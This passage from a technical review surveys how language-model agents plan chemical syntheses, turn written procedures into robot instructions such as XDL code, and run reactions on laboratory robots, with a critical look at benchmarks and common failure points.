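Once an agent has the right structure, it needs a sequence of reactions that starts from compounds it can buy and ends at that structure. The reactions can come from a published procedure, a retrosynthesis program or the language model itself, and each source leads to different mistakes.

### Finding a published procedure

For a well-known compound, a model only has to reproduce an existing procedure from its training data or look one up. In 2023, Boiko and colleagues tested models on seven simple compounds: acetaminophen (paracetamol), aspirin, benzoic acid, ethyl acetate, ibuprofen, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein. They asked each model for a detailed synthesis and graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark.

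| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Very detailed and chemically accurate procedure |
| 4 | Detailed and accurate, but without reagent quantities |
| 3 | Correct chemistry, but no step-by-step procedure |
| 2 | Extremely vague or unfeasible |
| 1 | Incorrect, or didn't follow the instructions |

Without web search, GPT-4 did best and Claude 1.3 was close behind, but every model got ibuprofen wrong. With web search, GPT-4 scored 5 in every trial for acetaminophen, aspirin, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein, and it was the only system to reach a 3 for ibuprofen. But it scored below some of the other models on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, possibly because these compounds are so common that the models could describe how to make them without searching.

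Boiko and colleagues acknowledge that the grading was subjective. The bigger limitation is that all seven compounds are standard, so the test mostly measured whether a model could retrieve a known answer. It provides little evidence about whether a model can plan a route to a molecule that nobody has made.

### Calling a retrosynthesis program

Many retrosynthesis programs use templates, which are rules extracted from databases of known reactions. One such rule might be that an amide can be made from an amine and an acid anhydride. Applying this rule to paracetamol gives 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride. The program looks up both in a list of compounds for sale and applies more templates to anything that isn't on the list. If every molecule could be taken apart in 50 ways, there would be 125,000 possible three-step sequences, so a search algorithm has to decide which sequences are worth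 extending.

ChemCrow's route planner is a similar tool, although it predicts reactions with a trained model instead of templates. Relying on such a program avoids many invented reactions, but the agent can't get a better route than the program finds. The language model's explanation is a weak check on the route, since the model can also write a fluent rationale for a bad one.

The quality of the single-step model, the component that proposes reactions, still matters when a language model directs the search. *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage* (2026) compared different single-step models inside three planners, two of them based on language models, while keeping the rest of each planner the same. The new DianShi models led to complete routes for more targets in all nine combinations of planner and benchmark, beating the strongest alternative by 5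 to 31 percentage points.

### Steering the search in words

A program can return hundreds of routes that all end in purchasable compounds, but a chemist may want only those that build a certain ring early. Writing a filter for every such preference is tedious. Some of ChemCrow's developers proposed having a language model read the routes instead, in a system now called Synthegy (Bran, Neukomm and colleagues, 2025, *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*). The chemist enters a target and a request such as "early imidazole ring formation". AiZynthFinder, an open-source retrosynthesis program, generates the routes, and software writes each one out as text, with the SMILES strings and the reactions in order. The language model then scores how well each route fits the request and gives its reasons.

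The language model never has to write a chemical structure, which the models available then did poorly. However, it only ranks finished routes, so it can't choose one that AiZynthFinder didn't generate.

To test the scores, Bran and colleagues wrote a script for each request. When the request was for an early ring formation, the script found the ring-forming reaction and gave more points the earlier it came in the synthesis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores agreed best with the scripts, while GPT-4o mini's did no better than chance. All the models had trouble with routes of up to 50 reactions. They tended to lump reactions together and get their positions in the route wrong.

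Synthegy appeared in the journal *Matter* in April 2026 with a test involving chemists. According to *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step*, a report from EPFL, the Swiss university where the team works, 36 chemists made 368 valid evaluations and agreed with the system 71.2% of the time on average. Chemists prefer different routes, so how good that figure is depends on how often they agree with each other.

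Bran and colleagues also had models judge reaction mechanisms, the electron movements that turn the starting materials into the product. A mechanism helps a chemist predict whether another part of the molecule will interfere. They divided 12 reactions into elementary moves and asked the models to score the correct move and five wrong alternatives at each step. Guessing would put the correct move first 17% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put it first 100% of the time on three reactions but only 42% of the time on the hardest. The prompt always supplied the correct earlier moves, which made the task easier than working out a whole mechanism, where one wrong move affects everything after it.

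Other planners give the language model more evidence for comparing routes. In *RetroPlanner* (2026), the model considers the plausibility of each reaction, the price of the starting materials and a round-trip check, in which a separate program predicts what the proposed ingredients would form. *RetroPlanner* leaves reaction conditions, yield and safety for future work, although whether a route is usable depends heavily on them.

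### Letting the model propose the reactions

A program limited to templates can fail on a molecule that needs an unusual reaction. *DeepRetro* (Sathyanarayana, Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) tries a template program first. If that fails, a language model proposes a single backward step, and software checks the proposed molecules for impossible bonding, instability and other signs of a nonsensical answer. Any molecule that passes but isn't for sale goes through the same process again.

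DeepRetro, using Claude 4 Opus, found complete routes for 183 of 190 targets in a standard benchmark drawn from patents, slightly more than the 177 found by the best conventional program in the comparison. A route counted as complete if it reached purchasable compounds, whether or not its reactions would work.

DeepRetro needed human help with harder molecules. Sathyanarayana and colleagues tried it on five complex targets, including the antibiotic erythromycin B, and each took 6 to 14 runs with a chemist's guidance. The chemists corrected a stereochemical error, chose protecting groups and, for erythromycin B, supplied an intermediate that DeepRetro needed. The system's checks missed many edge cases, and one bad early step could ruin the rest of the route. DeepRetro didn't find a route to any molecule that human chemists had not already made.

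General models working alone were still weak in early 2026. *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning* (2026) tested several, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and the best result was 1.9% accuracy in a single pass. Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Single Answer Is Not Enough* that benchmarks usually compare an answer with one published procedure, although there may be several good ways to make a molecule. But this limitation seems unlikely to explain a score so close to zero.

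Newer models do far better when they can revise their plans. In *Solvent*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five turns per target. After each proposed route, they told the model which of its starting materials were in stock and let it try again. A route counted as a success only if all its starting materials were in stock and every reaction passed an automated plausibility check. Averaged over four benchmarks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6% of the time, Kimi K3 63.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 56.5%.

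Solvent, an 8-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained for this task, reached 61.9%. It scored 18.8% at the shortest setting and improved with more turns. GLM-5.2 scored only 3.7%, despite having 753 billion parameters.

*Rachel* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) gives GPT-5.5 more than a stock list and lets it choose every reaction and decide when to stop. The surrounding software applies each step to the structures, checks it, and records the route and the current plan. Li and colleagues counted a route as closed if it was complete and a later search found a supplier for every starting material, except for some metal reagents that chemists prepare on the spot.

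GPT-5.5 closed 111 of 120 routes with Rachel and 95 without it. When the choices followed simple fixed rules instead, such as always taking the step that simplified the molecule most, only 6 to 15 routes closed. So the model's choices mattered, even though the software checked every step. On 25 difficult targets, mostly from studies published after GPT-5.5's training data ended, the model closed 24 with Rachel and 15 without it.

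A route can fail even if all its starting materials are for sale. Li and colleagues ran the steps through two programs that predict a reaction's product. For a set of 58 targets, both programs listed the intended product among their top ten predictions for 57.4% of Rachel's steps, compared with 71.7% for the benchmark's reference routes. The programs miss some good reactions, so a step that fails this check may still work. On the difficult targets, only 21.8% of steps passed, and nobody has tried those routes in a laboratory.

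*Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic published on 9 November. Three professors supplied four complex targets from their laboratories' unpublished work, and three Claude models each planned a route to every target without access to the literature. The professors reviewed the routes without knowing which model had written each one. All 12 runs produced a complete route, in 26 to 84 minutes.

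Noah Burns of Stanford called the routes "the kinds of initial retros I expect from early-year grad students". In two of the three professors' tests, parts of several routes matched chemistry that the professor's laboratory had used or investigated, and that the models could not have looked up. The models had also flagged some of the steps the professors doubted. But the models' choices were conservative, and the routes to one target, a large ring-shaped lipid, took 29 to 35 steps.

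### Where a plausible plan goes wrong

A synthesis plan can have correct structures and recognizable reactions and still fail in the lab. One common reason is an incompatible functional group, a part of the molecule that reacts when it shouldn't. For example, chemists use Grignard reagents, which are carbon–magnesium compounds, to form carbon–carbon bonds. If the other molecule also has a carboxylic acid group, the acid's hydrogen destroys the reagent before it can form the bond. Checking each group separately would miss this problem, so the planner has to consider the whole molecule at every step.

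Chemists often solve such problems with a protecting group, a temporary cap on the part that would interfere. Making nitroaniline directly from aniline gives a mixture, so a better route is to cap aniline's nitrogen with an acetyl group, attach the nitro group and then remove the cap. This takes three steps instead of one, so a planner that simply prefers short routes would wrongly choose the direct reaction. Planners also make the opposite mistake of including protecting steps that a route doesn't need, and EPFL says that Synthegy can spot them.

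A plan can also leave out an ingredient. In one of Rachel's routes, a step had to add bromine to a molecule. GPT-5.5 considered one version that included carbon tetrabromide, which supplies the bromine, and another with no source of bromine. It chose the complete version, but the software had given both the same warning about missing evidence. Counting the atoms on each side of the reaction would catch this kind of omission.

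Wrong quantities are harder to notice because the numbers usually look reasonable. Suppose an agent plans to make paracetamol from 2.18 grams (20 millimoles) of 4-aminophenol and 24 millimoles of acetic anhydride, a 20% excess. Acetic anhydride has a molar mass of 102.1 grams per mole, so the agent needs 2.45 grams. But it mistakenly looks up the molar mass of acetic acid, 60.1 grams per mole, and writes 1.44 grams.

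The multiplication is correct and 1.44 grams is a believable amount, but it is only 14.1 millimoles of acetic anhydride, so the anhydride runs out first. At most 2.13 grams of paracetamol can form, instead of 3.02, and at least 0.64 grams of 4-aminophenol stays in the mixture. Even if the reaction works perfectly, the chemist will record a yield of 71%. They might then spend days adjusting the temperature or solvent, when the only problem was a wrong molecular weight. A harness can prevent this by calculating every molecular weight from the structure of the compound that the protocol names.

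A model may also cite a paper that doesn't exist, which a database search will reveal. A real paper about a slightly different molecule is more troublesome, because the search will find it but the reported conditions may not suit the new compound. Someone has to compare the two structures and preferably read the experimental section.

Many plans also leave out the workup, which stops the reaction and separates the product from leftover reagents, and the purification that follows. On Boiko and colleagues' scale, a plan without these instructions would still pass, since a 3 required only correct chemistry. In a longer route, skipping these steps can ruin the next reaction. For example, acetic anhydride left over from one reaction can cap a free amine needed in the next before the intended reagent reaches it.

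## Turning written procedures into machine instructions

A typical sentence in a published procedure is "add the acid dropwise at 0 °C and stir overnight". A robot can't follow this instruction until someone fills in the details that a chemist would know from training.

The robot's instructions must specify which vessel holds the acid, which one receives it, how much to transfer and how fast. "Dropwise" leaves the rate unspecified. At about 20 drops to the milliliter, adding 10 milliliters takes a little over three minutes at one drop a second and about 17 minutes at one drop every five seconds. The difference matters because chemists often add a reagent slowly to stop the mixture from heating up.

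"Overnight" could mean 12 hours or 18, and the sentence doesn't specify a temperature. If a chemist leaves a flask in an ice bath overnight, the ice melts and the mixture slowly warms to room temperature. A robot with an electric chiller might hold the mixture at 0 °C until morning, and the reaction could be far from finished. The sentence also doesn't include a test for completion, though a chemist would normally check a small sample before starting the next step.

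One reasonable translation into pseudo-code would be:

```
cool reactor to 0 °C and wait until the mixture is below 2 °C
transfer 10 mL of hydrochloric acid (2 mol/L) from bottle_3 to reactor
    at 0.5 mL/min, stirring at 300 rpm
    pause whenever the mixture is above 5 °C
warm reactor to 20 °C over 1 h
stir at 300 rpm for 16 h
measure how much starting material is left in a sample
    under 2%: go to the next step
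    otherwise: stir for 2 h more and measure again
    after 3 failed measurements: alert the chemist
```

Only one of these numbers, 0 °C, comes from the original sentence. The volume and concentration of the acid may appear elsewhere in the procedure, but a person or a program has to choose the rest. The robot could run equally well with many other values, but the chemical result would be different.

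### Languages for laboratory machines

Much of the work on this problem uses XDL, the Chemical Description Language. Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow developed it for robots such as the group's Chemputer, a modular system that uses pumps and valves to move liquids between pieces of laboratory equipment. *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution* (Mehr, Craven and colleagues, 2020) described a version with 44 top-level steps, including "add", "separate" and "evaporate". Each step has defined properties, such as a vessel, a volume or a temperature. An XDL file refers to "the reactor" but not to any pump or valve, so the same file can run on different robots.

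A separate file, the hardware graph, records a particular robot's modules and how they connect. A compiler combines the two files. It checks whether the robot has suitable equipment for every step and reports anything missing, such as a heater that can reach the required temperature. Then it breaks each step into smaller ones until only basic machine operations remain. It also adds operations that a written procedure wouldn't mention, such as rinsing the shared tubing so that one reagent doesn't contaminate the next. Mehr and colleagues estimated that a robot with the six most basic modules could run about 60% of 523 published procedures.

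Mehr and colleagues translated the procedures with SynthReader, a program that uses 16,582 text patterns instead of a language model. One pattern recognizes phrases like "a solution of X in Y". If a procedure says only "reflux", meaning to boil the mixture while condensing the vapor back into it, SynthReader looks up the temperature in a table. They warned against trusting its output blindly, so editing software displays each step as an English sentence that a chemist can correct. With this system they made 12 compounds, including the anesthetic lidocaine. The Cronin Group later reported that the Chemputer had successfully run more than 50 procedures from an XDL database.

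The last lines of the pseudo-code need a branch that depends on a measurement. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025) describes adding conditional execution to XDL, which makes such branches possible. The robot still needs an instrument to take the measurement.

IBM researchers instead trained a model to do the translation. *Automated extraction of chemical synthesis actions from experimental procedures* (Vaucher, Zipoli and colleagues, 2020) defines 28 action types, including Add, Stir, Filter and a few labels for text that doesn't describe a usable operation. The researchers trained the model first on examples generated by rule-based programs, then on sentences annotated by hand. The model outputs an ordered list of actions, with details such as the amount of each substance. The researchers deliberately left out glassware, and the format can't express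 most instructions of the form "until the color disappears".

Vaucher, Schwaller and colleagues (2021) extended this approach in *Inferring experimental procedures from text-based representations of chemical reactions*, predicting the actions from the reaction equation alone with a dataset of 693,517 equations and matching action sequences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended it in *ChemActor* by fine-tuning a large language model to extract the actions from text.

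The properties defined for each action determine which details of a written procedure can be kept. *OSPAR* points out that some earlier datasets did not distinguish adding A to B from adding B to A, although chemists usually need the order to reproduce a reaction. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) uses an Add action with separate entries for the source, target, time period and method, so it can record both "over 20 minutes" and "dropwise".

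Emerald Cloud Lab's Symbolic Lab Language works at a higher level. A user calls a function for a whole experiment, such as `ExperimentHPLC` for high-performance liquid chromatography, and the laboratory's software can fill in settings that the user omits. When Coscientist requested its caffeine analysis, this software chose the column and the liquids run through it. Boiko and colleagues wrote that better results would require follow-up experiments with more carefully chosen settings. Samples have to match the laboratory's inventory, so the researchers gave Coscientist a searchable catalogue of 1,110 entries.

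Python scripts for liquid handlers usually need more physical detail. *Automation of protein crystallization scaleup via Opentrons-2 liquid handling* describes scripts that begin by specifying the shape of the source tubes, so that the robot doesn't submerge its whole pipette in the liquid. Language models are trained on a lot of Python and can use it to write almost any sequence of operations, but this flexibility makes the code harder to check than code in a language with 44 permitted steps.

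### Generating, checking and repairing code

XDL is easier to check than Python, but language models have been trained on very little of it. In *Errors are Useful Prompts*, Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023) asked a version of GPT-3 to translate ten procedures into XDL without explaining the language, and the model didn't produce valid XDL for any of them. Their system, CLAIRify, puts a description of XDL in the prompt and sends the model's output to a verifier, an ordinary program that applies fixed rules.

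The verifier first checks whether it can parse the file. It then checks that every action exists in XDL and has all its required properties and none that XDL doesn't allow. Finally, it compares the vessels and reagents in the steps with those the file declares and, if the user has provided one, with a list of what the laboratory has.

If the verifier finds errors, the harness sends the model the original instruction, the faulty plan and a list of the errors, and asks for a corrected version. Suppose the model writes a step that adds acid but doesn't name a vessel. The verifier reports the missing property, and the model adds "flask". If the robot has only a beaker, the next check reports that the flask is unavailable. The loop ends when the verifier finds no errors or after ten rounds.

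CLAIRify produced valid plans for 105 of 108 published procedures, compared with 92 for SynthReader. CLAIRify's plans went through the verifier 2.6 times on average, and missing properties were the most common error. Chemists who compared the two systems' plans without knowing their origin preferred CLAIRify's in 75 cases and SynthReader's in 13, and rated the rest about equal. CLAIRify's plans had fewer missing actions but more wrong ones.

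Skreta and colleagues also tested what information the model needed after a failure. The test used only ten procedures, but the differences were large.

| What the harness returned to the model | Valid plans |
| --- | --- |
| The faulty plan and a statement that it was wrong | 0% |
| The latest list of errors, without the plan | 30% |
| Every list of errors so far, without the plan | 50% |
| The faulty plan and its list of errors | 100% |

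The model could repair its code when given the code and a specific error message. The messages only covered whether the plan followed the rules of XDL and used available equipment, so the loop did not correct instructions that passed both checks but told the machine to do the wrong thing.

### From a paper to executable code

The Glasgow group later built ACRA, a system that starts from whole papers (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026, *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*). Its main agents use GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One agent extracts the procedures from a document. Another looks for missing details in the rest of the document and in chemical databases, and decides whether each procedure is complete enough to run. A third translates the procedure into XDL, with five similar procedures and their XDL code in the prompt as examples.

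The code then goes through three checks. A parser looks for errors in the XDL, including missing or invalid units. A critique agent compares the code with the original procedure and looks for missing or misplaced steps. Finally, the software simulates the run on a particular robot, which can reveal that a stirring speed or temperature is outside the machine's range. Any errors go back to the translating agent, for up to six rounds.

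Many written procedures are ruled out before translation. ACRA extracted 717 procedures from ten papers and classified 427 as executable, 89 as general descriptions and 201 as incomplete. These counts are rough, because the classification was right only 67.5% of the time in a manual check of 39 procedures. Most mistakes involved unclear references to chemicals or to general instructions elsewhere in the document.

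Pagel and colleagues tested the translation on three random samples of 50 procedures from the collection that Skreta and colleagues used. ACRA produced valid XDL for 99.33% of them, and 94.67% also passed the critique and the simulation. In a separate test with 75 procedures, removing the example library and the chemical databases lowered the share that passed every check from 93.3% to 85.3%. Two open models with up to 70 billion parameters produced no valid XDL.

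The 94.67% figure does not measure what share of the procedures would give the right product. The critique agent and the translating agent shared a base model, so they may miss the same errors. The group ran only six of the translated procedures on robots, and could not reproduce one of them, a published sugar synthesis, without substantial changes.

ACRA also had to guess where the text was vague. It turned one "dropwise" addition into a 10-minute transfer. A German procedure called for lifting the flask halfway out of a hot oil bath, which the robot couldn't do, so ACRA lowered the temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C instead. When the sugar procedure called for 30 extractions with ethyl acetate, ACRA treated the number as a misprint and changed it to three. All three decisions seem reasonable, but each changed the procedure or added to it, so a chemist would need a list of such changes to know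 which procedure the robot had run.

### Code that runs and chemistry that works

Code can be valid in its language and executable on a particular robot but still wrong for the reaction. Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2024) argued in an earlier preprint, *Validation of the Scientific Literature via Chemputation Augmented by Large Language Models*, that their approach was safe partly because "hallucinations will not be chemputable". This is true of invented commands, which the compiler will reject, but an invented temperature will compile if the heater can reach it.

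The 2026 abstract no longer includes this claim, and the paper contains a counterexample. When ACRA ran without its databases, it produced code that passed validation but set too high a temperature for refluxing a methanol solution (methanol boils at about 65 °C).

CLAIRify's paper has another example, although Skreta and colleagues present it as a success. The original procedure starts with a solution of m-CPBA, a strong oxidizing agent, cools it to 0 °C and adds a solution of a second compound dropwise. The model's plan amounts to this:

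```
put m-CPBA and solvent in vessel 1
cool vessel 2 to 0 °C for 3 minutes
put the second compound and solvent in vessel 2
transfer the contents of vessel 2 to vessel 1
```

The plan cools the wrong vessel, which is still empty at that point, and the m-CPBA stays at room temperature. It also leaves out "dropwise". The verifier reports no errors because every action exists and every vessel has a name. SynthReader's version was far worse, a single line that never added the second compound, which helps explain why chemists could prefer CLAIRify's plans despite such mistakes.

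Vaucher and colleagues measured validity and correctness separately. Their rule-based method always produced valid action sequences, but these were completely correct for only 21.9% of the test sentences. The trained model's sequences were valid 99.4% of the time and completely correct for 60.8% of the sentences. Many of the model's errors were minor, and results should be better on ordinary text because Vaucher and colleagues chose test sentences that were difficult for the rules.

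The model was particularly bad at recognizing instructions that it couldn't translate. Annotators marked 11 actions in the test set as unsupported, and the model identified none of them. In one case, the text described boiling a mixture with activated carbon, which absorbs impurities, and filtering it while hot. The product stays dissolved in the liquid, so the chemist keeps the liquid and discards the carbon. The model left out the carbon and produced an instruction to keep the solid.

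Some newer systems limit how much of the code a language model writes. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a model to convert a biological protocol into structured steps, then use fixed rules to turn those steps into robot commands. An instruction to wash a plate four times becomes 34 commands, including pipette tip changes. A different language model compares the commands with the original protocol and returns any errors for correction.

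With this division, the language model can't invent a command or forget a tip change. It can still misread "four washes" as "two washes", and the rules will then produce valid commands for two, though the second model may catch the mistake. *OSCAR* describes a laboratory robot whose builders left language models out of protocol writing for now because the same request could produce different steps each time.

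Software could catch some chemical mistakes with simple additional checks. It could compare every reflux temperature with the solvent's boiling point, or track what is in each vessel and warn when the code cools an empty one. It is harder to check whether 10 minutes is slow enough for a "dropwise" addition, because that depends on how much heat the reaction releases, how large the batch is and how well the equipment cools it.

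### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Even correct instructions are useless if the agent can't communicate with the equipment. Laboratory devices often have incompatible software, and connecting them can take specialists weeks or months. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to find and operate devices. It also works with other companies' models. Forlini (2026) describes the standard in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* as the company's first step into AI for physical equipment.

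A driver is the software that connects a computer to a device. It reduces the device's functions to simple operations called primitives. "Read" gets a value, such as the current temperature of a hotplate, and "write" changes one, such as its target temperature. An agent that knows these two operations still needs to know what a particular device can do and what might damage it.

Users supply this information in tags, which are notes in ordinary language attached to the driver. They can write the tags themselves or have an agent interview them about the equipment. A tag might give the weight of a robot arm, which isn't apparent from its code but affects how to move it safely. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for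 Claude* gives the example of limits on a robot arm's speed and angles.

An enforced limit offers more protection than a warning in the prompt, which the model might not follow. If the limit on a hotplate is 150 °C, a request for 200 °C should fail regardless of the model's reasoning. But the protection depends on someone having set the right limit.

An agent can control the devices through typed commands, code, or the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect models to tools. With code, it can combine commands for several devices into a script that runs without the model. Anthropic reports that Claude learned to align a laser by making small adjustments and watching the beam through a camera. Claude then wrote a script that performed the alignment with a single command.

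A script would suit the acid addition well. It could run the pump at 0.5 milliliters a minute and pause it as soon as the mixture got too warm, while a model might take several seconds to reason about each reading. The script would also do the same thing every time, which would make it easier to test. But it would respond only to the problems the model had written it to handle, which might not include a blocked tube.

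Anthropic says, based on its own early work with partners, that the standard cuts the time needed to connect devices to hours or minutes. Access is still limited to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers, and Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after developing more safety tests with them. For now, the standard doesn't work with equipment that has no programming interface. Anthropic also says that Claude still needs expert oversight when reasoning about space and physical processes. In one pilot, researchers had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples was not a software bug.

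There are also legal questions, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation will begin to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web.

The standard's main limitation for chemistry is that it describes devices rather than reactions. A hotplate with a 150 °C limit will accept a setting of 100 °C, even if the flask on it contains methanol. A pump will deliver the acid in ten seconds if its limits allow that flow rate. To prevent either mistake, the harness would need a separate check that accounts for what is in the flask.

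## Running planned reactions on robots

Since 2023, agents connected to equipment have made an insect repellent, several catalysts, semiconductor crystals one layer thick and a plate of light-emitting nanoparticles. Nearly all of this chemistry was already known. The demonstrations are small, ranging from a couple of reactions to a few dozen runs or a single plate, and the amount of work people did by hand varied a lot.

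### Couplings, an insect repellent and a light absorber

Boiko and colleagues asked Coscientist to run a Suzuki coupling and a Sonogashira coupling, which joins an aryl halide (an aromatic ring that carries a halogen) to a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond. They gave the agent an OT-2 liquid handler with two plates. The source plate held phenylboronic acid, phenylacetylene, several aryl halides, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent. The target plate, where the reactions would run, sat on the heater–shaker.

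The Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings both use an aryl halide, so an agent could easily combine it with the wrong partner. Coscientist correctly chose phenylboronic acid for the Suzuki coupling and phenylacetylene for the Sonogashira coupling. The team then detected the expected product of each reaction by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. This is good evidence that both reactions occurred, but it doesn't show that the yields were high, since even a low-yielding reaction can give a clear signal.

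ChemCrow ran its reactions on IBM's RoboRXN platform, which already accepts chemical steps as commands, so it had less to work out about the hardware. One user asked it to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent, and it made DEET, the active ingredient in many commercial sprays. Another request was for a thiourea organocatalyst (a metal-free catalyst containing a thiourea group) that speeds up the Diels–Alder reaction, a common way to build six-membered rings. ChemCrow made three, all known compounds named after the chemists Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto.

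Bran and colleagues report that all four syntheses gave the expected compounds. The chemistry was fairly easy, since a standard way to make a thiourea is to mix an amine with an isothiocyanate. But the requests described what the compounds should do without naming them, so the agent had to find suitable molecules before it could plan a synthesis.

ChemCrow also helped find a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of particular wavelengths. Researchers gave ChemCrow a dataset of known chromophores and asked for a molecule that absorbs most strongly at 369 nanometers. The agent cleaned the data, trained a model to predict absorption, picked the best match from a list of candidates and suggested a two-step synthesis. Chemists, rather than a robot, then made the compound and confirmed its identity by mass spectrometry and NMR.

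The compound absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometers, 33 below the target of 369. The prediction model's typical error was 37 nanometers, so a miss of this size is unsurprising. Bran and colleagues describe the result as approximately the desired property, which seems fair, although the compound would not suit a user who needed absorption at exactly 369 nanometers.

### Growing crystals at the first attempt

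Several of the 2026 demonstrations grow solid materials instead of mixing liquids. In chemical vapor deposition, hot gases react and leave a solid layer on a surface. The outcome depends on the temperature, gas flow and amounts of starting material, but also on the particular furnace, so a recipe that works in one laboratory may fail in another.

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think to adapt growth recipes for molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide to one laboratory's constraints. These semiconductors can form crystals a single layer thick. The model produced the recipes in minutes, and each material grew as a single layer on the first attempt.

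Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University did the experimental work. Wang told Sun Tao (孙滔, 2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, that students kept saying they needed to read more papers and try for a few more months. Wang thinks many published results depend on particular equipment, modifications and habits. The group therefore gave the model the conditions in the group's laboratory along with the literature, so that the model would choose among recipes the laboratory could run.

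Three first-time successes are impressive but don't establish a success rate. If each recipe had an independent 50% chance of working, all three would still succeed one time in eight. The materials are also chemically similar, so a model that gets one right is probably more likely to get the others right. The students estimated that the model saved months of work, but a proper comparison would need people to attempt the same materials without it. Repeatability is also an open question for this kind of growth. A 2026 systematic review, *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?*, uses vapor-grown molybdenum disulfide as one of its two cases.

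In the same project, an MXene, a layered material made of a metal and carbon or nitrogen, was harder to make. The team used Co-Scientist, Google's Gemini-based multi-agent system, which has no connection to Carnegie Mellon's Coscientist. The usual route starts from titanium tetrachloride, a toxic liquid that reacts violently with moist air. Co-Scientist suggested replacing it with hexachloroethane, a powder much easier to handle, and generated more than 200 recipes. According to Sun, the researchers first saw the material's characteristic signal after about 25 experiments in a semi-automated furnace.

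Schmidgall and colleagues report a layered material with important structural similarities to the titanium carbide they wanted, but they need further experiments to confirm its atomic structure. The model succeeded immediately with well-studied semiconductors, but it needed many runs to produce this possible match for the less familiar carbide.

*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes SynAgent, an agent system that ran 18 experiments in Tokyo on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. SynAgent wrote its own analysis procedures as new kinds of data arrived, and judged the films from X-ray diffraction patterns and electron microscope images. It made highly crystalline films and found that crystallization began abruptly above a threshold temperature, with the best growth between 650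 and 690 °C. That range is probably more useful to another laboratory than a single successful recipe, because it indicates how much room there is for error.

Some of the robotic work involves very little chemistry. Graphene-Info's *New embodied AI system realizes first AI-created graphene and graphene FET* describes Qumus, an agent system that runs a small robotic laboratory. The hard part of its work is finding and moving material one atom thick. Qumus peels flakes from bulk crystals, finds single layers of carbon under a microscope and stacks them into working devices, including a transistor.

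### Self-Building Labs

All these systems used equipment that people had already set up for the task. In *Self-Building Labs* (November 2026), Bai, Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the broader job of working out what a laboratory has, what a requested experiment needs and how to supply whatever is missing.

The user provides photographs of the room, the devices' model numbers and their software connections. The system uses these to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory, where it can plan a robot arm's movements and check for collisions. A simulated plan for carrying a plate across the bench often works on the real robot the first time. Gripping the plate or pushing it into a slot requires millimeter precision, so the agent practices these steps on the real arm with cameras and force sensors. It saves successful movements as scripts, as Claude did when aligning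 a laser.

In the main experiment, the system made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. The plan combined four acidity levels, four proportions of a stabilizer and three proportions of the sulfur source, giving 48 combinations that would fill a 96-well plate with two wells of each. The system checked which pipettes and tips the OT-2 had, wrote the code and tested it in a simulator. It also recorded a digital fingerprint of the reviewed file so that the control software would reject any later change.

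The OT-2 then carried out 236 commands to fill the plate. A robot arm on a rail took 19 stages to move the plate to a sealing machine and then to a plate reader. The reader kept the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and measured how much light each well absorbed and emitted.

The brightest wells at 560 nanometers were among the least acidic, and the emission in the best one was still growing at the last measurement. Bai and colleagues say this fits the gradual growth of quantum dots, but the evidence is indirect because emitted light doesn't directly show the particles' size or composition. The ranking of the wells might also have changed if the experiment had continued.

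People prepared the stock solutions in fume hoods, pipetted them into the source plate and approved the plan. They could also stop the whole workflow at any time.

A separate experiment used RoboChem-Flex, an existing machine that pumps small portions of liquid through a tube under a lamp. The agent received the machine's published description, photographs, videos and software connections. In about 90 minutes it built a digital twin and a model of the machine's 28 fluid channels. After calibration, its predictions of when liquid would reach a sensor were off by less than 1.4 seconds in 12 test trips lasting 5 to 10 minutes.

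The agent then ran ten light-driven reactions that attached tetrahydrofuran, a common solvent, to another molecule. It varied the amounts of tetrahydrofuran and catalyst and the time under the lamp, and an NMR instrument in the flow path measured the product. In the seven runs the researchers compared, the ratio of the product signal to a reference signal ranged from 0.30 to 0.36. The machine evidently made the product repeatedly, but such a narrow range is little evidence that the agent found better conditions.

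Other parts of the project involved no synthesis. The system designed and printed a plastic holder to keep vials upright in a stirring device, then used a robot arm to install it. It also learned to open the drawer of a chromatography instrument built for manual use and load a plate. The most ambitious demonstrations, in which mobile robots carry samples between workstations and between floors, exist only in simulation.

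### Human and machine contributions

The word "autonomous" covers very different amounts of human work in these experiments.

| Experiment | Runs | Evidence of product | What the agent did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coscientist, couplings | Two reactions | Chromatography and mass spectrometry | Chose reagents and conditions, wrote and repaired the code | Supplied stock solutions, moved plates |
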